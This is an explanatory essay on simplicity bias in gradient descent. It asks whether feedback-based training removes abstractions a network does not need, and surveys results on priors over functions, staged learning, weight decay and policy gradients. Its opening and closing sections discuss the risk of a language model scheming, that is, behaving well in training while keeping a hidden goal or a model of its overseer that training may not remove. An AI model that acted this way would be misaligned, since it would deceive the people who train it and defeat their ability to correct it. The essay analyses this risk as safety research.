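# Simplicity bias in gradient descent, and whether training removes internal abstractions a network does not need

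## The claim, its four steps and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. Usually a great many settings of the weights would do equally well on those examples, but training tends to reach settings that compute fairly simple rules, such as a smooth curve through the data points rather than an erratic one, or a pattern rather than a list of exceptions. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It is one kind of inductive bias, which is anything that leads training to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

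Simplicity bias is a large part of the usual explanation of why networks perform well on inputs that were not in their training data. It also figures in a dispute about AI safety. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn first from an enormous body of human writing and then from ratings of their answers. Some researchers worry that such a model might end up scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Others reply that training should remove a hidden goal, because the goal does not improve the model's results in training and networks tend towards simplicity. This reply draws on real observations, but it combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for all.

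### The published claim

The best-known version comes from the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) would detect this and make it less likely in future, because the circuitry behind the plot "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance" (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, calls this claim false because he expects training to improve a model's ability to score well without changing its goal.

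A few months earlier, Belrose had given a different reason for the same conclusion. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) says that gradient descent has "a strong tendency to favor the simplest solution which performs well", and that secret murder plots do nothing to improve the feedback a model gets. On this account, training removes the plot because it adds unnecessary complexity, whereas in the later essay training removes it because its parts are more useful elsewhere. The second mechanism could operate without any simplicity bias, provided the network has little spare capacity. In a very large network with plenty of unused capacity, a new skill can develop without displacing anything old, so the argument again depends on simplicity bias.

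Taken apart, the inference has four steps:

1. Training favours simple functions. A function here is the input-output rule a network computes, whatever happens inside it.
2. A network that computes a simple function has simple internals.
3. Further training on feedback removes internals that earn no reward.
4. The abstractions people worry about, such as a hidden goal or a model of the overseer, earn no reward.

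Steps 1 and 2 concern what training arrives at, while step 3 concerns what happens to an abstraction the network already has. Step 3 does not follow from the first two, because training could be unlikely to build an unneeded abstraction and still have no tendency to remove an existing one. The version about reusing circuitry skips steps 1 and 2 and depends entirely on steps 3 and 4.

### A network that sorts shapes

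Suppose a small network receives pictures of red or blue squares and circles, and has to answer "square" or "circle". Each shape is red as often as it is blue, so colour doesn't help predict the answer.

The network consists of units in layers. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, usually applies some simple fixed operation to the sum, and passes it on. The last layer produces a probability for each answer. The loss is a single number for how badly the network is doing, and a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If it gives 0.9 to "square" and the picture shows a square, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is about 0.69. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

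*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the form in everyday use, estimates the slopes from small random batches of pictures. Belrose makes much of the fact that this calculation takes in everything inside the network, which is why she thinks gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. It's true that every weight gets a slope. But the slope can be zero, and then the weight stays where it is.

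When the network processes a picture, its units take on a pattern of activity, and this pattern is its representation of the picture. A feature is a property that can be read from the representation, such as shape or colour. An abstraction is a feature general enough for many of the network's computations to use; in a language model the interesting ones are things like "this text is false" or "this is a test". To find out whether the shape network encodes colour, a researcher records its activity on a few thousand pictures and trains a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activity and has to say "red" or "blue". If the probe succeeds, colour is present. Whether the network uses colour is another matter, and to settle that the researcher has to alter the colour signal inside the network and watch whether the answer changes. (Researchers have probed real networks for shape and colour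 in much this way.)

Colour is an unneeded abstraction in this network, meaning that removing it would not raise the loss on the training pictures. Whether an abstraction is unneeded depends on the pictures as well as the task. If every square had been red and every circle blue, colour would have worked as well as shape.

Suppose the network first learned to write full captions, such as "red square" or "blue circle", and was then trained on shape alone. It would no longer need the concept of colour that it had needed in the first phase. Language models have a roughly similar history. In pretraining, the long first phase, they learn to predict text. That text is full of liars, examiners and people concealing what they want, so concepts for all of these are useful for predicting it well. Post-training, the shorter phase that follows, shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is feedback-based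 training, which uses ratings, preferences or automatic rewards. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the main methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to guide a model towards the desired behaviour. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the network on pairs of better and worse answers. According to the paper, both methods work by changing, in effect, the data on which the model trains.

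So pretraining has already given the network a reason to form most of the abstractions in dispute. The important question is whether they survive the second phase of training, and a bias against acquiring them would not settle that.

### Four measures of simplicity

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call "simplicity" a highly ambiguous term. They were criticising people who use it to argue that scheming is likely, but the criticism applies equally to arguments that scheming is unlikely. At least four measures of simplicity are in use.

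The description length of the function is the number of bits it takes to write down the input-output rule. "Say square if there are corners" is short, while a rule that gives an arbitrary answer for each possible picture is extremely long. The number also depends on the language used to write the rule. Belrose and Pope point out that if the language is efficient, meaning it gives short codes to likely rules, then "simpler" just means "likelier", and nobody can use an intuition about simplicity to discover which rules are likely.

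The number of active units, meaning those that take part in the computation, measures the internals directly. The size of the weights, usually calculated as the sum of their squares, also measures the internals. Many developers keep weights small during training by using weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It is less clear whether gradient descent keeps weights small without such a rule. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) describes the conjecture that it does, as a by-product of how the optimizer works, and cites several papers with strong evidence against it.

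The last term is the length of the program the network implements. This differs from the description length of the function because one function can have many programs. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table and one who works out each product by repeated addition give the same answers by procedures of very different length. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay, gives a reason to doubt that training favours short programs. Short programs often need a lot of computation. For example, "try every move and keep the best" takes one line to write but can take a very long time to run. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer (the essay's illustration is at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each). Gradient descent selects for whatever performs best within that limit, which could well be a large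 collection of rules of thumb.

There are others besides these four. Belrose and Pope mention a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the local learning coefficient, which is low when a solution sits in a broad basin of weights that all perform about equally well.

A very small case is enough to make the measures disagree. Suppose the early layers of the shape network have already boiled each picture down to two signals, *s* (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and *c* (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The rest of the network only has to output *s*. Each remaining unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, and contributes its signal times the product of the two. Here are three ways to do it:

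| | One shape unit (weights 1 and 1) | A hundred shape units (weights 0.1 and 0.1 each) | One shape unit, plus a colour unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | output *s* | output *s* | output *s* |
| Active units | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Program | pass *s* on | pass on a hundredth of *s*, a hundred times, and add up | pass *s* on; compute *c* and ignore it |

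The network with the hundred copies is by far the most complex of the three when measured by the number of units. When measured by the size of the weights, it ties with the remaining network for simplest, and the network with the spare colour unit is the most complex. The description length of the function is the same for all three.

Ordinary training can produce the redundant version by itself. Suppose the hundred incoming weights are fixed at 1, the outgoing weights start at zero, and gradient descent adjusts only the outgoing weights. Every unit carries the same signal, so every outgoing weight gets the same gradient, and they all rise together until each reaches 0.01. The trained network then uses all hundred units to compute a one-line rule, so step 2 fails here if "simple internals" means few active units.

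The column with the colour unit is closer to the case the safety argument is about. That network computes exactly the same function as the one with a single shape unit, so a preference for simple functions, however strong, does not favour either one. Removing the colour unit takes something that acts on the internals, such as weight decay, which would do it slowly. The loss alone would not change the incoming weight, because while the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weight has no effect on the answer. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the strong form of step 3, that gradient descent optimizes everything on the causal path to the loss and "leaves no slack". An idle colour unit isn't on that path. In real networks, outgoing weights are rarely exactly zero, random batches change them, and units share their inputs with other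 units that affect the answer, so the toy case shows only that removal doesn't follow from simplicity of function.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 is the easiest to study. Theorists can prove which functions training reaches first or most often in idealised networks. Experimenters can train a network on pictures in which every square is red and every circle blue, then show it a blue square to see whether it classifies by shape or colour. Neither kind of result shows what else the network encodes, because a network that answers "square" may still represent colour internally. It is also unclear how far step 1 holds. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes SGD as a greedy search that takes the nearest improvement and finds solutions that are "not necessarily the simplest".

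Step 2 requires looking inside the network. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set yet compute their answers in essentially different ways, which lead them to behave differently on new inputs. Equal performance on the training set doesn't mean that two networks compute the same function everywhere. But the training loss depends only on the training set, so a developer can't determine which internals a network has from its performance there. Probes can help, but they detect whether an abstraction is present, not whether the network uses it.

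Step 3 calls for running the same probe on the same model before and after feedback-based training. The other approach is to put a behavior into a model deliberately and then try to remove it. In 2023, a commenter on Belrose's essay who thought SGD should actively destroy "unnecessary" processes proposed building a model that betrays others in a game-like world, then counting how many rounds of training on new data it takes to remove the ability. Even if the betrayal stops, the machinery for it may still be there, unused. If it persists, that may be because of how the experimenters put it in, and a goal that arose by itself might be more or less fragile.

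Step 4 is about rewards, and it needs checking separately for each abstraction. Belrose's remark that murder plots don't improve feedback is plausible for a finished plot, but much less so for the abstractions a plot would use. A model that represents what its rater believes can please the rater better, and another commenter in the same thread noted that planning and gaining knowledge help on many benchmarks. The direct test is to remove the abstraction and see whether reward falls. Developers' reports that a model represents being in a test show only that the representation exists. If that representation also raises the model's score, it doesn't count as unneeded, and step 3 gives no reason to expect training to remove it.

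## Mathematical results on why networks favour simple functions

Of the four steps, the claim that training favours simple functions has the firmest mathematical support. There are two main accounts. The first is that a network with randomly chosen weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, even before any training. The second explains why a network that starts with tiny weights tends to learn its task in stages, beginning with the simplest part. The accounts use different measures of simplicity, and both deal with networks that have learned nothing yet.

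### What random weights compute

A network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, has 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations. A function assigns an output to each combination, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied such a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that pass on their sum if it is positive and otherwise output zero. They checked that the network could express almost any of these functions. Then they drew all the weights at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to 10^10 times.

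Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fit a law in which the function of rank *r* has probability 1/(88.7*r*), so the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws. If the law holds for every function, the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common.

The common functions were the simple ones. The researchers measured simplicity by writing each function's 128 answers in a row and computing the row's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many distinct phrases a compression algorithm must store to reproduce it. A row of zeros needs far fewer phrases than a row of coin flips. Lempel-Ziv complexity is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the row, which no algorithm can compute in general.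 Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

The theory behind the experiment is an upper bound on the probability *P*(*f*) that random weights produce the function *f*:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the approximate complexity of the function, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the architecture but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

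The reason comes from coding theory. A neural network's rule for turning weights into functions has a short description. Anyone with that description could in principle work out how often each function comes up and give the frequent ones short code words. A function with probability 1/1024 would get a code word of about 10 bits. Describing that function in full takes those 10 bits plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network, so a frequent function can't be very complex.

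The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common, but a network that gave all 2^128 functions the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that their argument shows what form a bias takes if one exists, but doesn't prove that one does. The evidence that real networks have the bias comes from sampling them. Besides the small network, the researchers tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 photographs and again found that the more likely ways of labelling the photographs were simpler.

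Researchers call *P*(*f*) the prior over functions. It is the total probability of all weight settings that compute *f*, so for the shape-sorting network it includes both settings with an idle colour unit and settings without one.

### Whether SGD follows the prior

Networks are trained with SGD, not by drawing random weights until a set fits the data. The prior can therefore explain trained networks only if SGD finds each function that fits the data with roughly the same probability as random drawing would.

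The idea of treating SGD as a kind of sampling predates this debate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analysed SGD with a constant step size, which first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the weights it visits approximate a Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by updating a prior on the data. This posterior is over weights, but the relevant distribution for simplicity bias is over functions, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function.

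*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared two probabilities for each function *f* and training set *S*. The first, *P*_B(*f*|*S*), is the probability that a network with random weights computes *f*, given that it gets every training example right. For functions that fit the data, this equals *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*), where *P*(*f*) is the prior probability of *f* and *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so the prior's bias among these functions is unchanged. The second, *P*_SGD(*f*|*S*), is the probability that SGD ends at *f* when it starts from random weights and stops on first fitting all the training data.

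In their main experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. The researchers identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 further images, which allows about 10^30 possible functions. They trained the network a million times and drew a million functions from the Bayesian distribution. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. For the most likely functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling.

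Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias. They found similar agreement for other architectures and datasets, including film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Smaller differences depended on settings such as the batch size and optimizer. These could matter a good deal in practice, but they are small compared with the variation in the prior, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude.

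For the Bayesian half of the comparison, drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the researchers approximated it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of what an infinitely wide random network computes. A Gaussian process does not learn features, meaning that it does not adjust its internal representation to the task, but it still predicts rather well which functions SGD finds. This strongly supports step 1, but it is a reason to be cautious about step 2, because systems with and without learned internal features can arrive at the same functions.

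### How strong the bias has to be

Early researchers could not change the bias very much, so the good performance might have come from some other property of networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the bias by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. In deep tanh networks, the bias towards simple functions weakens as the spread of the random weights grows, whereas in ReLU networks the spread has little effect on it.

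They again used functions of seven inputs, training a ten-layer network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and testing it on the other 64. Networks whose weights started with a spread of 1 did well on the test when the target function was simple. Networks that started with a spread of 8 did much worse, although they too fitted all 64 training examples. A learner with no bias, choosing evenly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training examples, would do no better than guessing.

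Surprisingly, the network with the spread of 8 still had an enormous simplicity bias, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If *P*(*f*) falls as 2^(−*K*), each 60-bit function is 2^40 times less likely than each 20-bit one, but there are about 2^40 times as many, so the two groups are equally likely. If the bias is half as strong, so that *P*(*f*) falls as 2^(−*K*/2), each 60-bit function is only about a million times less likely, and the 60-bit functions as a group are about a million times more likely.

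According to Mingard and colleagues, ordinary networks are close to the balanced case, in which every level of complexity is about equally likely before training and the data then determine which one results. A function that is wrong on half of all inputs has a chance of about 5 × 10^−20 of fitting 64 randomly chosen examples, while one that is wrong on a tenth of them has a chance of about 0.1%. The researchers multiplied the prior by a probability of this kind, and the result predicted well how complex the functions found by SGD would be.

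Belrose's statement that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well needs some qualification. Any particular simple function has a huge advantage over any particular complex one, but simple functions as a group gain such an advantage only from the data. When the target was very complex, neither the strongly nor the weakly biased networks did well. Mingard and colleagues also allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and say their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning helps.

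### How training adds one unit at a time

The prior does not describe the order in which a network learns things. In many training runs, the loss stays almost flat for a while, drops quickly, then flattens again at a lower level. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain these stages by measuring a function's simplicity by the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express it, rather than by Lempel-Ziv complexity. Depending on the architecture, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across the picture) or an attention head (a component that moves information between words in a language model).

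The explanation starts from fixed points, which are settings of the weights where the loss has zero slope in every direction, so training stops changing them. If a network with one unit has learned as much as one unit can, we can copy that unit into a network with a hundred units and set the other 99 to zero. The large network then computes the same function, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is also at a fixed point. For ReLUs and many other kinds of unit, splitting the original unit into several proportional copies also gives a fixed point. Under mild conditions, the fixed point in the large network is a saddle, which means that the loss decreases in some directions away from it. Every solution available to a smaller network therefore reappears as a fixed point, usually an unstable one, in every larger network of the same design.

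They also prove that certain relationships between weights, once present, last for the rest of training. Two units with identical weights receive identical slopes, so they stay identical. A unit with all its weights at zero generally stays at zero. The weight settings that satisfy such a relationship form an invariant manifold, a region that training can't leave once it is exactly inside. In this region, a hundred-unit network may behave as if it had only two units, and Zhang and colleagues call this smaller number its effective width.

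These results hold for an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Put together, they describe how a network gets from *h* effective units to *h* + 1:

1. The network is near a saddle where it does as well as *h* units can. The slopes are tiny and the loss is on a plateau.
2. A small deviation grows until it breaks one of the relationships that kept the effective width at *h*.
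3. The weights move along the manifold for *h* + 1 effective units, and the loss drops.
4. They come close to the best solution with *h* + 1 units. If this fits the data, learning stops. Otherwise it is another saddle and the process repeats.

For this to work, the deviation has to break one relationship and leave the rest nearly intact. In linear networks, where units only multiply and add, the reason is that some patterns in the data are stronger than others. Take the simplest version, with one incoming weight *u* and one outgoing weight *v* for a given pattern. While both are small, they follow

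d*u*/d*t* = *s* · *v*,  d*v*/d*t* = *s* · *u*

where *s* is a singular value, which measures how strongly the pattern in the input goes with a pattern in the desired output. Each weight drives the growth of the other, and both soon grow in proportion to e^(*st*).

Suppose two patterns have singular values 3 and 1, and all the weights start at about 0.001. The first pattern grows as 0.001 · e^(3*t*) and reaches size 1 when e^*t* = 10, at *t* ≈ 2.3. By then the second has grown only to 0.001 · 10 = 0.01. This matches the general formula, which puts the second pattern at about ε^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁) for initial size ε, since 0.001^(2/3) = 0.01. At this point the network has in effect learned only the first pattern. The second takes about another 4.6 units of time to reach size 1, twice as long as the first took. If the weights had started at 0.1, the second pattern would already have been at about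 0.2 when the first reached 1, and the two stages would have overlapped.

A simplified form of attention learns in stages for a different reason. Each head grows faster as it gets larger, roughly as d*v*/d*t* = *v*², so small differences in the random initial values decide which head learns first. If one head starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

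In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) report that stages caused by the data lead to trained networks with low-rank weights, while stages caused by the initialization lead to sparse ones. In the low-rank case, all hundred units may be active and carry the same pattern, as the hundred shape units did in the earlier example. In the sparse case, a few units are active and the others stay near zero. Both networks are equally simple when measured by effective units, so even a theory that defines simplicity in terms of units doesn't imply that few units are active.

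The fixed points and manifolds exist in deep networks too, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only networks with two layers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how a deep ReLU network with very small initial weights leaves its first saddle, where all weights are zero. Along the fastest way out, a single pattern dominates the later layers, though the first few layers may carry several. The dominance increases slowly with depth. Its guaranteed factor grows as the fourth root of the layer number, so it doubles between layer 1 and layer 16. It is a conjecture that later saddles follow in the same manner.

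### Starts that are not small

This account gives a reason to expect that a network won't acquire an abstraction it doesn't need. In the earlier example of a network that sorts shapes, colour is unrelated to the answer, so the singular value for colour is zero. A colour signal that starts at 0.001 is therefore still at about 0.001 when the network has learned shape.

But suppose the network starts with the idle colour unit from the earlier table. The slope of the loss for the unit's incoming weight is zero, as before. The slope for its outgoing weight is proportional to the correlation between colour and the network's remaining errors, which is also zero, so neither weight changes. The network therefore keeps its colour unit, under the same equations that keep colour from growing in the first network.

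In the process that Zhang and colleagues describe, the number of effective units starts small and only rises. This requires the weights to begin near a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and the path out of each saddle to stay near a manifold with only a few more. Large random weights violate the first condition, and networks that start with them generally show no stages. Networks of tanh units probably violate the second. The initial weights don't have to be small, since a linear network with large weights that are close to low-rank also learns in stages. If that network begins with about the right number of effective units, however, the loss simply falls quickly.

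A pretrained language model is a very different starting point, with large weights and a great many effective units, most of them useful for predicting text. The result supports step 1 for networks that begin with very little structure, but it gives no reason to expect feedback-based training to reverse the process, so it does not support step 3. Pretraining may even leave in place much that a model does not need. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers, rather than training, removed up to half of the deeper layers of large language models, and the models kept their performance after brief further training.

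### Whether the bias comes from the architecture or the optimizer

The two accounts attribute the bias to different sources, which matters for the safety argument. If the bias comes from how an architecture turns random weights into functions, it takes effect when training starts from random weights, which feedback-based training does not. If it comes from the optimizer, it could keep acting throughout training, which would support step 3 more strongly.

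In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that networks favour simple functions because of their architecture. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs and treated the result as a picture. One of their measures breaks the picture down into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A picture made of two equally strong waves, with frequencies 1 and 9, scores 5. Smooth pictures score lower than noisy ones.

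Random ReLU networks almost always had low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh or sine units became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) lowered complexity, and normalization (rescaling a layer's activity to a standard range) kept weight size from affecting it. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. The number of units per layer made no difference. Random transformers, the architecture behind most language models, produced sequences of low complexity, though changing their components could also change how complex the sequences were. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

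Simplicity bias therefore depends on components that engineers have chosen, no doubt partly because networks with them work, and is not a property of all neural networks. As further evidence that the bias doesn't require gradient descent, Teney and colleagues cite studies in which gradient-free training methods generalised about as well. They do not claim that the optimizer has no influence, and they note that gradient descent can find complex functions that random sampling would almost never find.

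Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, put more weight on training. They trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs and varied only the scale of the initial weights, from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value or thereabouts. They then measured how much the test accuracy of the finished network still depended on that scale. With plain SGD at a low learning rate (the step size η), accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network got more than 99.5% of its training examples right. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left this gap essentially unchanged. With a standard recipe, which combines a higher learning rate with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, the gap vanished and accuracy was 94.2%. (Adam and Muon, two other optimizers, left a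 gap of about four points even at the low learning rate.)

A model with two weights shows how such a trace can last. Let the output be *abx*, with weights *a* and *b*, and let the loss be (*abx* − *y*)². Only the product *ab* affects the output. With infinitely small steps, *a* changes at the rate −2(*abx* − *y*)*bx* and *b* at the rate −2(*abx* − *y*)*ax*. The rate of change of *a*² − *b*² is therefore

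−4(*abx* − *y*)*abx* + 4(*abx* − *y*)*abx* = 0

The difference between the squares keeps its initial value throughout idealised training. Weight decay erodes it, and so do the finite steps and random batches of real SGD, though at very different speeds. For SGD with batch size *B*, Das and colleagues estimate the amount of forgetting by summing η²/*B* over all the steps. In their runs with batches of 128 at the low learning rate, the sum was only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why training longer didn't help. They present these formulas as a way to organise the results and do not claim a theorem for real networks.

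They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from the forces that accumulate during training, not from the prior at initialization. The experiment supports the claim about training better than the claim about the prior. All the networks in the main comparison had the same architecture, so they shared whatever it contributed. They also used batch normalization, which makes a network's function nearly independent of the scale of its weights. The functions before training were probably much the same across the whole range, and the networks differed in how far each step of training could move them. The results show that the path of training can determine whether a network generalizes, but not how much the architecture contributes. They also come from only one image dataset and one family of networks.

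The scale of the initial weights is also not an abstraction of the kind at issue in step 3. But the idea that forgetting depends on accumulated step size, and not on how well the network fits its data, could be useful there. For optimizers like Adam, the estimate is the sum of the learning rates, which was several tens in the image experiments with batches of 128. For a feedback phase of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, the sum would be 0.01. The formula may not apply to language models at all, and Das and colleagues list pretraining and fine-tuning them among the settings that most need testing.

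## Mathematical results on what removes a structure already learned

A network loses an abstraction only if something changes the weights that produce it or the weights that use it. The gradient of the loss is usually zero for an abstraction that training does not need, but weight decay, the randomness of small batches, and the side effects of learning something else act on weights regardless of their purpose. Some of these effects are strong in pretraining. Nearly all of them weaken as the learning rate falls, and published recipes for reinforcement learning use learning rates several hundred times lower than those for pretraining.

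### Components with no gradient

Imagine a dial *m* on one component of a network. At 1 the component works as it does now, and at 0 it is gone. If the component adds *c*(*x*) to the network's output *z* on input *x*, the slope of the loss for the dial is

∂*L*/∂*m* = average over the training inputs of ℓ′(*z*) · *c*(*x*)

where ℓ′(*z*) is the rate at which the loss on that input changes with the output. A component that is inactive on every training input has *c*(*x*) = 0 throughout, so the slope is zero. The weights inside it usually have no slope either. A ReLU whose incoming sum is well below zero on every training picture outputs zero, and would still output zero after any small change to its weights.

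If the component is active but the loss is the same at every strength, the slope of the loss with respect to that strength is again zero. Equal loss at full strength and with the component removed isn't enough to guarantee this, because the loss might be lower at half strength. In that case gradient descent reduces the component to the best strength and leaves it there.

Reinforcement learning gives the same result by a slightly different route. The model samples a response *y* to a prompt *x* with probability π(*y*|*x*) and receives a reward *R*. Training then follows the policy gradient, the slope of the expected reward:

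∇*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) · ∇ log π(*y*|*x*)]

A component that is inactive on the training prompts has no effect on the probability of any response. Its part of ∇ log π is zero for every sample, so it gets no update at all. A component that changes the response without changing the reward does get updates, but they cancel on average. Suppose a weight *w* makes a model open its answers with "Certainly" with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) and with "Sure" otherwise, and both openings earn reward *r*. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p* for "Certainly" and −*p* for "Sure", so the expected update is

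*p* · *r* · (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) · *r* · (−*p*) = 0

The weight wanders at random, with no tendency towards zero.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models on automatic rewards, samples several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero by convention, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient to any weight. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports a run in which 15.75% of 20,832 groups had no variation in reward. *DAPO* (2025) found that the number of prompts the model always answers correctly kept growing during training, and its method discards such prompts and samples others.

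Training does reduce the weight of a component that lowers reward. If "Certainly" earns 0.1 less than "Sure", the expected update to *w* is −0.1 · *p*(1 − *p*). The update shrinks as the behaviour becomes rare, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller than at *p* = 0.5. The recipe in *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses 64 prompts per step with 8 responses each, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would appear about once every 2,000 steps.

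Training may also remove a component's effect while leaving most of the component in place. Take a colour unit with incoming weight *u* and outgoing weight *v*, and suppose any influence of colour on the answer now raises the loss. Under idealised training *u*² − *v*² stays constant, as in the two-weight model of the previous section. If *u* starts at 1 and *v* at 0.2, training stops when *v* reaches 0, when *u* has fallen only to √0.96, or about 0.98. The network still computes colour at 98% of its former strength, and a probe would find it. If both weights had started at 1, they would have shrunk towards zero together.

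### Weight decay

Weight decay needs no slope. In AdamW, the version of the Adam optimizer that most of the recipes below use, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write the update to a weight θ as

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · *m̂*/(√*v̂* + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay, *m̂* is a running average of the weight's slope, *v̂* is a running average of the squared slope, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the slope is always zero, only the first term is left. After *n* steps it has multiplied the weight by (1 − ηλ)^*n*, which is very nearly

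exp(−ηλ*n*)

With a learning rate of 3 × 10^−4, a weight decay of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, as in a large pretraining run, the exponent is −15 and an unused weight shrinks to about 3 × 10^−7 of its original size. With a learning rate of 10^−6, the same decay and 10,000 steps, which would be a fairly long reinforcement learning run, the exponent is −0.001 and the weight keeps 99.9% of its size. A pathway through ten such weights in a row would keep 99% of its strength.

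Published recipes bear out the contrast. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a family of open language models. Its 7-billion-weight model read 5.93 trillion tokens (pieces of text, roughly words) in batches of about 4.2 million, which makes 1.4 million steps. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10^−4 and averaged about half that. With a decay of 0.1, which Bergsma and colleagues describe as standard in pretraining, an unused weight would shrink to less than a billionth of its size. The next stage, a shorter one on higher-quality text, would shrink it by a further 40% or so. (Olmo 3 exempts its embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, from decay.)

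Decay shrinks unused weights much more slowly in the later phases of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives settings for three phases of training one model with about a billion weights. The phases can be compared by 1/(ηλ), the number of steps in which decay reduces an unused weight to 37% of its size. This is 25,000 steps in pretraining, at the peak learning rate, and 2.5 million in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the learning rate is 10^−6 and the decay is 0.01, it is 100 million. The Olmo team extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days, which even at one step per second would be under 2 million steps. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) sets the decay in fine-tuning to 10^−7, so the same reduction would take at least 100 billion steps. All of these are open models, and the settings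 of the largest commercial models could differ, but they would have to differ by several orders of magnitude for decay to matter.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that AdamW's weights amount to a moving average of recent updates, so an old update's contribution fades unless newer ones renew it. Bergsma and colleagues find that the best averaging period shrinks as a share of the run as a model trains on more text per weight, to about 1% at a thousand tokens per weight. Pretraining therefore does remove structure that has stopped being useful, and most of what a model has at the end is there because updates from the training text kept renewing it. Grokking, in which small networks replace memorised answers with a general rule long after fitting their data, is a related effect. Such removal gives step 3 very little support, since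 the abstractions in dispute are useful for predicting human text.

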